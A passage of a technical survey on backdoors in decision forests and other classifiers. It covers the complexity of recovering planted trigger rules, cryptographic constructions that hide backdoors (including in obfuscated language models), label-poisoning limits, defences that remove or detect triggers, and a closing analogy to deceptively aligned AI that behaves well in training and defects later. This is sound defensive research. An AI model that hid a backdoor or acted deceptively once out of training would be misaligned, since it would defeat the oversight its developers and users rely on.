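This question combines "there is" with "for all". An NP question is whether something easy to check exists, so it needs only "there is", while a coNP question needs only "for all". A proposed rule is not easy to check in this case, because checking a rule in a forest is itself coNP-complete.

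Questions of this form, where the innermost condition can be checked in polynomial time, make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains both NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it is larger than either. Each call to a SAT solver decides one NP question, so a single call cannot settle a $\Sigma_2^p$ question unless the formula is made much larger. The defender can instead alternate between a solver that finds candidate rules and one that searches for counterexamples, but the number of rounds can be exponential in the worst case.

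An exact solution seems possible for forests that predict a number, although Huang and colleagues conjecture that none exists. They reason that a search cannot go through all possible target values one by one, but a finite forest can produce only finitely many outputs, and an SMT solver can treat the target value as another unknown. The search would still require a lot of computation.

### The shortest rule for a given input

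Complexity results about recovery come mostly from research on explaining predictions. A sufficient rule for an input is a set of its feature values that determines the predicted label, whatever values the other features have. For a triggered input, the trigger is a sufficient rule. The decision problem is whether an input has a sufficient rule with at most $k$ feature values.

Audemard and colleagues stated in 2021 that this problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for forests. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found a technical gap in that proof and gave a new proof. Their result covers both majority and weighted votes, so it also applies to boosted trees. For a single tree, the problem is only NP-complete.

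The new proof starts from formulas that are true when every literal in at least one group is true. Such a formula is easy to turn into a forest. Each of its $n$ groups becomes a tree that votes 1 if the whole group is true, and another $n-1$ trees always vote 1. A single true group then gives label 1 the $n$ votes it needs. The hardness comes from a known $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem. Given a set of values that makes the formula true whatever the other variables are, the problem is to decide whether some $k$ of those values would be enough.

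Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem remains $\Sigma_2^p$-complete even if no tree exceeds a constant size. The difficulty comes from the interaction of many trees, so a forest of very simple trees can be as hard to analyse as a forest of complex ones.

A defender who has recovered only some of a trigger's features, as in the breast cancer experiment of Huang and colleagues, may want to know what share of the inputs matching those features get the target label. Computing that share exactly is #P-complete for forests. #P is the class of problems that count the solutions to an NP question, and researchers believe it is much harder than NP. However, a defender rarely needs the exact figure and can estimate it from a random sample.

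### A short rule without a triggered input

Without a triggered input, the defender has to search for a rule that forces a chosen label from any starting input. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) call such a rule a global explanation in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*. In the November 2025 version, they prove that finding a short one is coNP-hard even if both the trees and the rule have constant size.

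Their proof uses the clique problem, which is to decide whether a group of $k$ people who all know each other exists within a larger group. Suppose there are four people, Ann, Bob, Cem and Dora. Everybody knows everybody else, except that Dora knows neither Ann nor Bob. To look for a group of three, give each person a yes-or-no feature for membership of the group and build these trees:

- For each of the two pairs of strangers, four identical trees vote 1 unless both strangers are in the group.
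- For each of the four people, one tree votes 1 if that person is in the group.
- Nine trees always vote 0.

That makes 21 trees, so label 1 needs 11 votes. Some possible groups get these results:

| Group | Votes from stranger trees | Votes from person trees | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Ann, Bob | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Ann, Bob, Cem | 8 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Bob, Cem, Dora | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
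| all four | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A pair of strangers takes away four votes, as many as all the person trees together can supply. Label 1 therefore wins only for a group of at least three people who all know each other. For larger problems, the number of copies of each stranger tree grows with the number of people, and the number of constant trees changes to match. No tree uses more than two tests.

The rule "every input gets label 0" has no conditions, and it holds exactly when no such group exists. Deciding whether zero conditions are enough is therefore coNP-hard. This hardness comes from checking a single rule rather than from choosing among many.

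If the defender limits the rule to a fixed number of features, finding a rule is little harder than checking one. The thresholds in the trees determine which ranges are worth trying, so there are only polynomially many candidate rules. One counterexample per candidate proves that none works. The problem therefore falls from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to coNP, and a defender could solve it with polynomially many calls to a SAT solver. For rules on three MNIST pixels, however, that means trillions of calls.

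### Rules with a majority certificate

Unlike rules in general, a rule planted by editing always has a majority certificate, which means that more than half of the trees obey the rule individually. A defender who expects an edited forest can therefore search only for rules with a certificate and check each candidate tree by tree in polynomial time. This removes the "for all" part of the question and brings the problem back to NP.

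Finding the shortest such rule is still hard if it can have any number of conditions. Audemard and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete for a given input, even in a forest with only one tree. Their proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is like deciding whether $k$ guards at street crossings are enough for every street to have a guard on at least one end.

The two problems match because a forest can represent the streets. Each street gets a tree that votes 1 if there is a guard at either end. With $s$ streets, another $s-1$ trees always vote 0, so label 1 wins only if every street tree votes for it. If three streets form a triangle with crossings P, Q and R, the rule "if there is a guard at P, then label 1" fails because the street between Q and R may have no guard. The rule "if there are guards at P and Q, then label 1" holds because all three street trees then vote 1. The shortest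 rule for label 1 therefore has as many conditions as the smallest set of guards that covers every street.

This forest shows that recovery is hard whether or not the defender has an input to start from, so it supports the claim of Huang and colleagues better than their own theorem does. Planting a rule with a majority certificate takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a forest has such a rule with at most $k$ conditions for a chosen label is NP-complete if $k$ can grow.

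But a typical trigger uses only a few features. For any fixed number of features, a program can try every candidate rule and look for a majority certificate for each, which takes polynomial time. The gap between P and NP then disappears, although the polynomial may be too large for the search to be practical.

A defender with one triggered input has a much faster option. Audemard and colleagues' simple method, which drops one condition at a time for as long as a majority of trees still obey the rule, takes at most about

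$$\text{number of features} \times \text{total number of nodes}$$

steps. When it recovers the planted rule from an edited forest, as it does if the original vote was clear, both planting and recovery take polynomial time.

### The tasks side by side

The table summarizes these results for forests with yes-or-no features and two labels. The hardness results carry over to numerical features, because a yes-or-no feature is a special case of a numerical one. "Majority rule" means a rule with a majority certificate, and P marks tasks that can be solved in polynomial time. In the last two columns, the limit on features or the number of trees stays fixed as the problem grows.

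| Task | One tree | Forest | Forest, fixed limit on features | Fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one of a list of joint paths with few changes | P | P | P | P |
| Get a chosen label with few changes | P | NP-complete | P | P |
| Check a known rule | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | P |
| Shrink a majority rule for a given input until no condition can go | P | P | P | P |
| Find the shortest majority rule for a given input | NP-complete | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
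| Find the shortest sufficient rule for a given input | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find the shortest majority rule for a label, with no input given | probably not P | NP-complete | P | probably not P |
| Find the shortest rule for a label, with no input given | probably not P | NP-hard and coNP-hard | coNP-complete | probably not P |
| Compute the share of inputs meeting a condition that get a label | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | P |

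Completeness strictly applies only to the yes-or-no versions of these tasks, such as whether a rule with at most $k$ conditions exists. The exact search of Huang and colleagues (second-to-last row) belongs to $\Sigma_2^p$, but the hardness results above do not show that it is complete for that class.

Ordyniak and colleagues show that a polynomial-time method for finding the shortest rule for a single tree, when no input is given, would contradict a standard assumption about the clique problem. They do not know whether the task is NP-hard, which is rare for a natural problem with this kind of evidence of hardness.

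### When short rules are easier to find

Trying all possible rules with at most $k$ features takes roughly $n^k$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the problem. This is polynomial for every fixed $k$, but each additional feature multiplies the work by $n$. A better method would take $f(k) \cdot n^c$ steps, where the power $c$ does not depend on $k$. Problems with such a method are called fixed-parameter tractable. Parameterized complexity, a branch of complexity theory, studies the difference between these two kinds of running time.

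A single tree with a short rule falls between these cases. Ordyniak and colleagues try every set of at most $k$ features with all $2^k$ ways to fill in their values, and check each candidate against the tree. With 784 yes-or-no features, there are about 640 million candidate rules with exactly three conditions to check. They also show that a fixed-parameter method for this task is unlikely to exist.

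The same is true of changing at most $k$ features to get another label in a forest. In the example with Ann, Bob, Cem and Dora, the empty group gets label 0, and changing at most three features can give label 1 exactly when three of the people all know each other. A method that ran in $f(k) \cdot n^c$ steps would therefore find cliques of size $k$ just as efficiently, and nobody has found a method that does. Problems at least as hard as finding cliques of size $k$ are called W[1]-hard.

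Researchers generally assume that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithm. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, so the results on short rules are less secure than the NP-completeness results.

### Forests with few trees

With a fixed number of trees, one can merge the forest into a single tree. Attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each leaf of the final tree corresponds to one combination of leaves, and its label is the majority of their votes. With $t$ trees of at most $L$ leaves each, the merged tree has at most

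$$L^t$$

leaves. Checking a rule or finding the fewest changes to a label then takes polynomial time for any fixed $t$, because both are easy for one tree. The shortest sufficient rule remains NP-complete, since it is already NP-complete for one tree.

Merging is practical only for very small forests. Three trees with eight leaves each have at most 512 combinations of leaves, but three trees with 2,400 leaves each can have almost 14 billion. The 200-tree MNIST forest is far too large to merge.

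Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. If the number of leaves per tree is also bounded, several of the tasks become fixed-parameter tractable in the number of trees, even if there are very many features. They also point out that some of these tasks translate into clique problems, for which effective search programs exist.

This advice applies to someone who can choose the model before training, so it cannot help a customer who has already received a large forest. Replacing a forest of 200 trees with one of three would make the model easier to check, but it would also lose much of the stability that comes from averaging many trees.

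### Forests built to be checked

Another way to avoid hard cases is to restrict training so that it produces a forest from an easy class. The large-spread forests of *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* are an easy class for checking local robustness, but not for recovering backdoor rules, because those rules leave most features free to change by any amount.

Getting the same guarantee for backdoor rules would require each feature to appear in only one tree. Conditions in different trees would then involve different features and could not conflict, so a triggered input that can reach a wrong leaf in each of several trees separately could reach all of those leaves at once.

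In such a forest with an odd number of trees and two labels, a rule holds exactly when it holds in a majority of the trees. The majority certificate, which misses valid rules in the orchid forest, would no longer miss any, and checking any rule would take polynomial time. The exact search would also take polynomial time for rules with a fixed number of features.

The loss of accuracy would be much greater than for large-spread forests. If 200 trees shared the 784 pixels of an MNIST image equally, each could use about four, which is too few to recognise a digit well. The restriction would suit small ensembles better. It would also expose edits of the kind Huang and colleagues describe, which insert the same few features into many trees, because a recipient could find the repeated features by reading the file.

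### Worst-case and typical forests

NP-completeness describes a problem's hardest inputs. If P and NP are different, no polynomial-time method solves every input, but one may still solve almost all the inputs that occur in practice. The forests in these proofs differ greatly from trained ones. In the 3-SAT construction, almost half of the trees are single leaves, and label 1 wins only if all the other trees vote for it. There is no reason to expect a random forest trained on data about flowers or network traffic to encode the same problem.

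Kantchelian and colleagues note that models from common training methods may be easy to evade in practice, despite their own hardness result. Their solver took acceptable time on ordinary models, but not on one trained to resist evasion. The proofs give no way to predict whether a particular forest will be easy or hard to evade.

Recovery may be easier still for forests with planted rules, because planting adds structure that a defender can search for. Each edited tree obeys the rule on its own, and the inserted tests repeatedly use the same few features. A proof that recovery is hard for arbitrary forests does not show that it is hard for forests produced by the planting method. To use NP-hardness as protection, an attacker would have to hide the rule inside a hard instance, and the method of Huang and colleagues is not designed to do this.

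A polynomial-time method can still be impractical. When the limit is three features, trying 10 trillion changes for each record takes polynomial time, but a solver with no polynomial guarantee may be much faster. For a defender with a suspicious forest, measurements on similar forests are more useful than hardness results or polynomial-time guarantees.

These hardness results also all depend on P and NP being different, which nobody had settled by the end of November 2026. If they were equal, every task in the table that belongs to NP, coNP or $\Sigma_2^p$ would have a polynomial method, and the attacker's claimed advantage would disappear at that level. But even a proof that they are different would not guarantee that planted rules are hard to find. For that, an attacker needs a way to generate forests whose rules are, with high probability, hard to recover, the kind of guarantee cryptography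 aims to provide.

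## Backdoors hidden by cryptography and defences with proofs

NP-completeness does not guarantee that typical instances are hard, so an attacker who wants to hide a backdoor needs a procedure that generates a random problem together with a secret solution that others will almost never find. The classic example is multiplying two large random primes. The product is quick to compute, but no published method recovers the primes from it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

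Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is quick to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Most of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. As far as anyone knows, P ≠ NP would not guarantee this, because the hard instances might be too rare to generate. Lattice problems partly address this concern. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the task is to find a short step from one point to another. A fast method for solving certain random problems would provably also find short steps in every lattice, including the hardest ones.

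### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to hide backdoors in classifiers. A dishonest trainer delivers a model and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer change the label of any input by altering the input slightly. Their example is a bank that outsources its loan model. The trainer could sell applicants advice on which small details to alter, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

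A backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. This definition has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see.

In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and read the labels. This result covers every classifier, including tree ensembles, and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model treats part of each input as a possible signature and changes the label if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find any input on which the altered and original models differ. Seeing triggered inputs does not help someone without the key make new ones, a property called non-replicability.

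A company that offers a forest's predictions through a web service could hide a backdoor from its customers in this way. A customer who received the program would have a better chance of finding the backdoor, because the construction does not try to conceal the signature check. They could delete the check, but reading it would not tell them how to produce a valid signature. By contrast, the file of a forest edited by the method of Huang and colleagues contains the trigger values.

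In the white-box version, the tester sees the complete model and the training data. This result covers only certain neural networks with one hidden layer, in which training sets the hidden layer at random and learns only how to weight its outputs. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues give two constructions:

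- For networks with cosine units, detecting the pattern is as hard as finding short steps in lattices.
- For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, undetectability relies on the planted clique problem. This is the problem of finding a large group of people who all know each other after someone has added it to a random network of acquaintances.

Random forests also use random numbers, to select records and features, but these proofs do not cover them.

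The lattice-based backdoor is provably well hidden, but it has two weaknesses. The trainer triggers it by adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change learns the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out the more basic problem that the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider without the key can efficiently outperform the trainer at changing labels.

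### Constructions from 2024 and 2026

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to neural networks trained by any method, if the trainer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. An honest trainer might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

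Their proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The latter guarantees that if two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. The resulting backdoor is also non-replicable. Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical, and note that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. An ordinary forest file is not obfuscated, so this result does not apply to it.

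Bogdanov and colleagues present a backdoor that is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. It works in a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The secret is a substantial change to the input that leaves the output almost the same. Such changes also exist for honestly trained networks of this kind, and the trainer's only advantage is knowing one of them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find one in polynomial time.

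The trainer could also use the secret to prove ownership. A verifier needs only two queries to check the claim, and forging a proof would require breaking the cryptographic assumption. The watermark for random forests described earlier has no such guarantee, and a solver forged trigger sets for it on the MNIST digits.

### Backdoors planted only through labels

All these attackers tamper with random numbers or code. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who influences training only through the data's labels cannot get the same protection.

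If training on labelled examples produces a working backdoor, the training program has learned to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same program to get their own trigger detector. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, training will not plant the backdoor.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with two kinds of secret trigger. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when learning the trigger meant solving a hard lattice-type problem.

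The argument does not depend on the type of model, so it also applies to forests, but it has three conditions. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to obtain before an attack. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor is meant to work on. This excludes the retraining loop of Huang and colleagues, in which the planter selects records by reading the trees. Finally, the output must show whether the backdoor was triggered. Kaneko's language models produced a fixed phrase, but a digit classifier gives a genuine 8 the same label as a triggered 3.

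### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that no test can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The idea comes from earlier work on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 17 + 25 reliably, draw a random number, say 60, and ask the program three questions:

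1. 17 + 60, which is 77.
2. 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100.
3. 77 + 65, which is 42 modulo 100.

Each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 17 + 25 wrong when asked for it directly.

To do the same for a classifier or another model, the defender must know something about the structure of the true labels. If a linear formula predicts them well, the defender can draw two random inputs on a straight line through the input in question and extrapolate from the suspect model's predictions for both. The median of several such estimates is reliable, because the random inputs are usually ones the attacker has not corrupted.

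This is an advantage over smoothing, a defence that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed in 2022. Smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs. It protects only against triggers that change the input by less than the noise. An attacker can evade it by making a larger change, such as turning four pixels from black to white, or by corrupting the labels of all inputs near a chosen one.

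Another method in the 2024 paper covers some labels that decision trees can produce. It assumes $n$ yes-or-no features with uniformly random values, and true labels that match a tree of depth at most $\log_2 n$. Any such labelling is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether an odd or even number of features in some set are "yes". In a tree this shallow, every parity that contributes has a weight of at least $2/n$, so a suspect model that is almost always right must also give it a noticeable weight. The defender then works in two steps:

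1. Query the suspect model to find all parities with a substantial weight.
2. Estimate their weights again from clean labelled data, and build a new model from them.

The weights come from clean data, so the new model is almost the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor. The method needs only the suspect model's labels, so that model can be a forest. The method takes polynomial time, while the standard method for learning such labels from scratch takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps.

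However, the suspect model's error rate must be at most on the order of $1/n^2$, or about one error in 10,000 inputs for $n = 100$ features. The MNIST forests of Huang and colleagues misclassify almost 6% of clean images, and digit images are far from uniformly random, so the proof does not apply to these forests.

### Spotting a trigger when someone uses it

The defender can also try to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (preprint 2024, ITCS 2025), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues formalised this as a game in which the trigger is one complete input rather than a few feature values.

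Take a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that assign the label 0 or 1 to inputs with $n$ yes-or-no features. The class might contain all decision trees up to a certain size. The game goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the class that gives $x^*$ the other label but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
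4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete function but not the one it might have replaced. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could take any two functions that differ on one rare input and call either the original. The defender could then do no better than guess at random.

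How often the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class, written $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of labels. If computing time is unlimited, the best winning probability that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\cdot\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

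where $\Theta$ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost always if and only if

$$\varepsilon = o\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})}\right)$$

In words, the share of altered inputs has to be much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

An example with $d$ equally likely inputs, on which the class can produce every combination of labels, shows why the defender fails above this threshold. The attacker picks one combination at random and changes only the label of the trigger, which makes up $1/d$ of the inputs. The result looks like any other random combination, so the defender cannot tell that a label was changed.

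Below the threshold, the defender can predict what the original function would have said about the suspicious input:

1. Draw about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and label them with the function received. With probability at least 4/5, none of them is an altered input.
2. Use a learning method to predict the label of the suspicious input from this sample.
3. Repeat with new samples and take the majority prediction.
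4. Raise the alarm if the majority disagrees with the label that the function itself gives.

A larger sample improves the prediction but is more likely to include altered inputs. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the sample can be much larger than the VC dimension, as accurate predictions require, and still be unlikely to include any. The proof guarantees a winning probability of at least $1 - 15 \cdot \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F}) \cdot \varepsilon$. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and one altered input in ten million, this bound is 99.85%.

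The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. If the class has a polynomial-time learning method that works for every distribution, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than random guessing against every attack on polynomial-size circuits. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and one of polynomial size can compute anything that an efficient program can compute on inputs of a fixed length.

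The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, changes its output only at the trigger, and obfuscates the result. The obfuscation hides which input the attacker changed, even from a defender who is looking at that input.

The two functions differ on only one of $2^n$ inputs, and the VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits is polynomial. This is far below the threshold, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The backdoor is hidden only because finding it takes too much computation.

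### Deep leaves in a single tree

A single decision tree is much easier to defend. The defender follows the suspicious input to its leaf and counts the different features tested on the way. If the count is too high, the defender flags the input. This takes about as long as classifying the input once.

The proof assumes binary features and uniformly random inputs, so each new test on a path halves the share of inputs that pass. A leaf at depth $k$ therefore receives $2^{-k}$ of all inputs.

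Random inputs seldom reach deep leaves, because a tree has only so many leaves. In a tree with $s$ leaves, the share of inputs that reach depth $k$ or more is at most

$$s \cdot 2^{-k}$$

With 1,000 leaves, less than 0.1% of inputs reach depth 20 or more, since $2^{20}$ is about a million.

A rarely used trigger, on the other hand, must reach a deep leaf in the original or the altered tree. Let $a$ be the depth of its leaf in the original tree and $b$ the depth in the altered one. The two paths together test at most $a + b$ different features. Any input that agrees with the trigger on those features reaches the same two leaves, so the trees give it different labels too. These inputs make up a share of at least $2^{-(a+b)}$, but the trees may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$. Therefore

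$$2^{-(a+b)} \le \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is less than one in a trillion, then $a + b$ is at least 40.

For example, suppose the original tree has a single test and gives label 1 whenever $x_1$ is true. The attacker wants one particular input with $x_1$ true to get label 0. Adding a test on $x_2$ changes the label for a quarter of all inputs, and adding another on $x_3$ reduces this to an eighth. To affect fewer than one input in a trillion, the attacker needs 39 extra tests, which puts the trigger's leaf at depth 40.

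The original tree could also contain the deep leaf, as a rare exception that the attacker removes so that the trigger reaches a shallow leaf. The defender would miss this. But the attacker has to choose the original tree before the trigger is drawn at random, so with 1,000 leaves the trigger has a less than 0.1% chance of reaching depth 20 in that tree. In all other cases, $a$ is at most 19 and $b$ is at least 21. A defender who raises the alarm at depth 20 or more is therefore wrong less than 0.1% of the time, both on random inputs and on triggers.

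In general, for an error rate of at most $\delta$, the defender raises the alarm when

$$2^{-\text{depth}} \le \frac{\delta}{s}$$

and the guarantee holds if $\varepsilon < \delta^2/s^2$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $s = 1{,}000$, this gives the depth of 20 and the limit of one in a trillion used above.

Christiano and colleagues note that learning methods can already defend single trees under uniform inputs, because a defender who holds the tree can compute its label for any input the method requires. But those methods generally need many labels, while the leaf-depth check needs only one path.

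The guarantee does not cover the rules that Huang and colleagues plant. A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions holds for one uniform input in 1,024, which is far too often for the guarantee to apply. Numerical features cause the opposite problem, because two tests can isolate a very narrow range, such as a petal width between 0.69 and 0.71, so a shallow leaf may receive almost no inputs. A defender would then have to measure how many ordinary inputs reach each leaf rather than its depth. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a similar check would work for other functions that divide the inputs into regions with constant labels, perhaps even without uniform inputs, but they have not proved it.

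### Forests between trees and circuits

Forests can express more than single trees of similar size. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard et al., 2021) shows that the construction from the 3-SAT proofs, with one tree per clause and enough constant trees, works for any CNF formula (a list of clauses that must all be true). It also notes that the translation takes linear time.

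Take a formula with 30 clauses of two variables each, all different:

$$(x_1 \vee x_2) \wedge (x_3 \vee x_4) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_{59} \vee x_{60})$$

A forest of 59 small trees can express this function, but a single tree would need more than a billion leaves. There are $2^{30}$ inputs with exactly one true variable in each clause. For each of them, the tree has to test all 30 true variables, because making any of them false would change the label. No two of these inputs have the same true variables, so no two can share a leaf.

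The leaf-depth argument fails for forests because rare combinations of leaves are normal. In the earlier forest of 21 trees that each test a different feature, every input reaches a combination of leaves that only about one in two million inputs shares, so a rare combination is not evidence of a trigger.

Looking for unusual values in the middle of a computation can fail too, as an example in Christiano and colleagues shows. With four features, it compares these two formulas:

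$$f = x_3 \wedge x_4, \qquad f^* = \big(((x_1 \vee (x_4 \wedge x_2)) \wedge x_2) \vee (x_4 \wedge x_3)\big) \wedge x_3$$

The two formulas differ only when $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true and $x_4$ is false. The same pattern works for any number of features. With 50, the formulas differ on about one input in $10^{15}$, yet every gate of $f^*$ receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. The trigger therefore causes nothing unusual at any single gate. Simplifying $f^*$ would expose the trigger, so a defence might have to start with that step.

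The impossibility result for circuits may not extend to forests. The attacker in its proof needs obfuscated circuits, and the theorem does not show that polynomial-size forests can express them.

Only the result for unlimited computing time applies directly to forests, because it covers every class of functions. A class with VC dimension $d$ must contain at least $2^d$ functions, so counting the possible forests gives an upper bound on their VC dimension. The bound is about 6 million by a rough count for forests with 200 trees, 2,400 leaves per tree and 784 black-or-white pixels as input. With this bound, a defender with unlimited time wins the game at least 99% of the time if the attacker alters at most one input in ten billion.

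Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Polynomial-size forests are a special case, because logarithmic-depth circuits can evaluate the trees and count their votes. A defence for these circuits would therefore also protect forests, but a proof that no such defence exists would leave the question open for forests. Later work does not appear to have settled it. Kaneko's theorem covers forests only if the backdoor comes from labels and the defender has examples of triggered inputs.

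### The analogy with deceptive AI

Christiano and colleagues wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI systems safe. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains the motivation. A deceptively aligned AI system would behave well in training so that it could act uncooperatively later. In the analogy, the original function is a system that always cooperates, the altered function is the deceptive system, and the trigger is an input that shows training is over.

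They see the random trigger as the flaw in the analogy, because a deceptive system's trigger would instead depend on the system's own reasoning about whether it is still in training. A defence that retrains the model and takes a vote may work in the game only because a random trigger is unlikely to appear in the samples. Retraining could also produce another deceptive system, since ordinary training produced the first one.

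Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the leaf-depth check does, but they know of few examples. ARC also suggests changing the game so that the defender can see how the attacker produced the altered function, much as a developer can observe training. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger.
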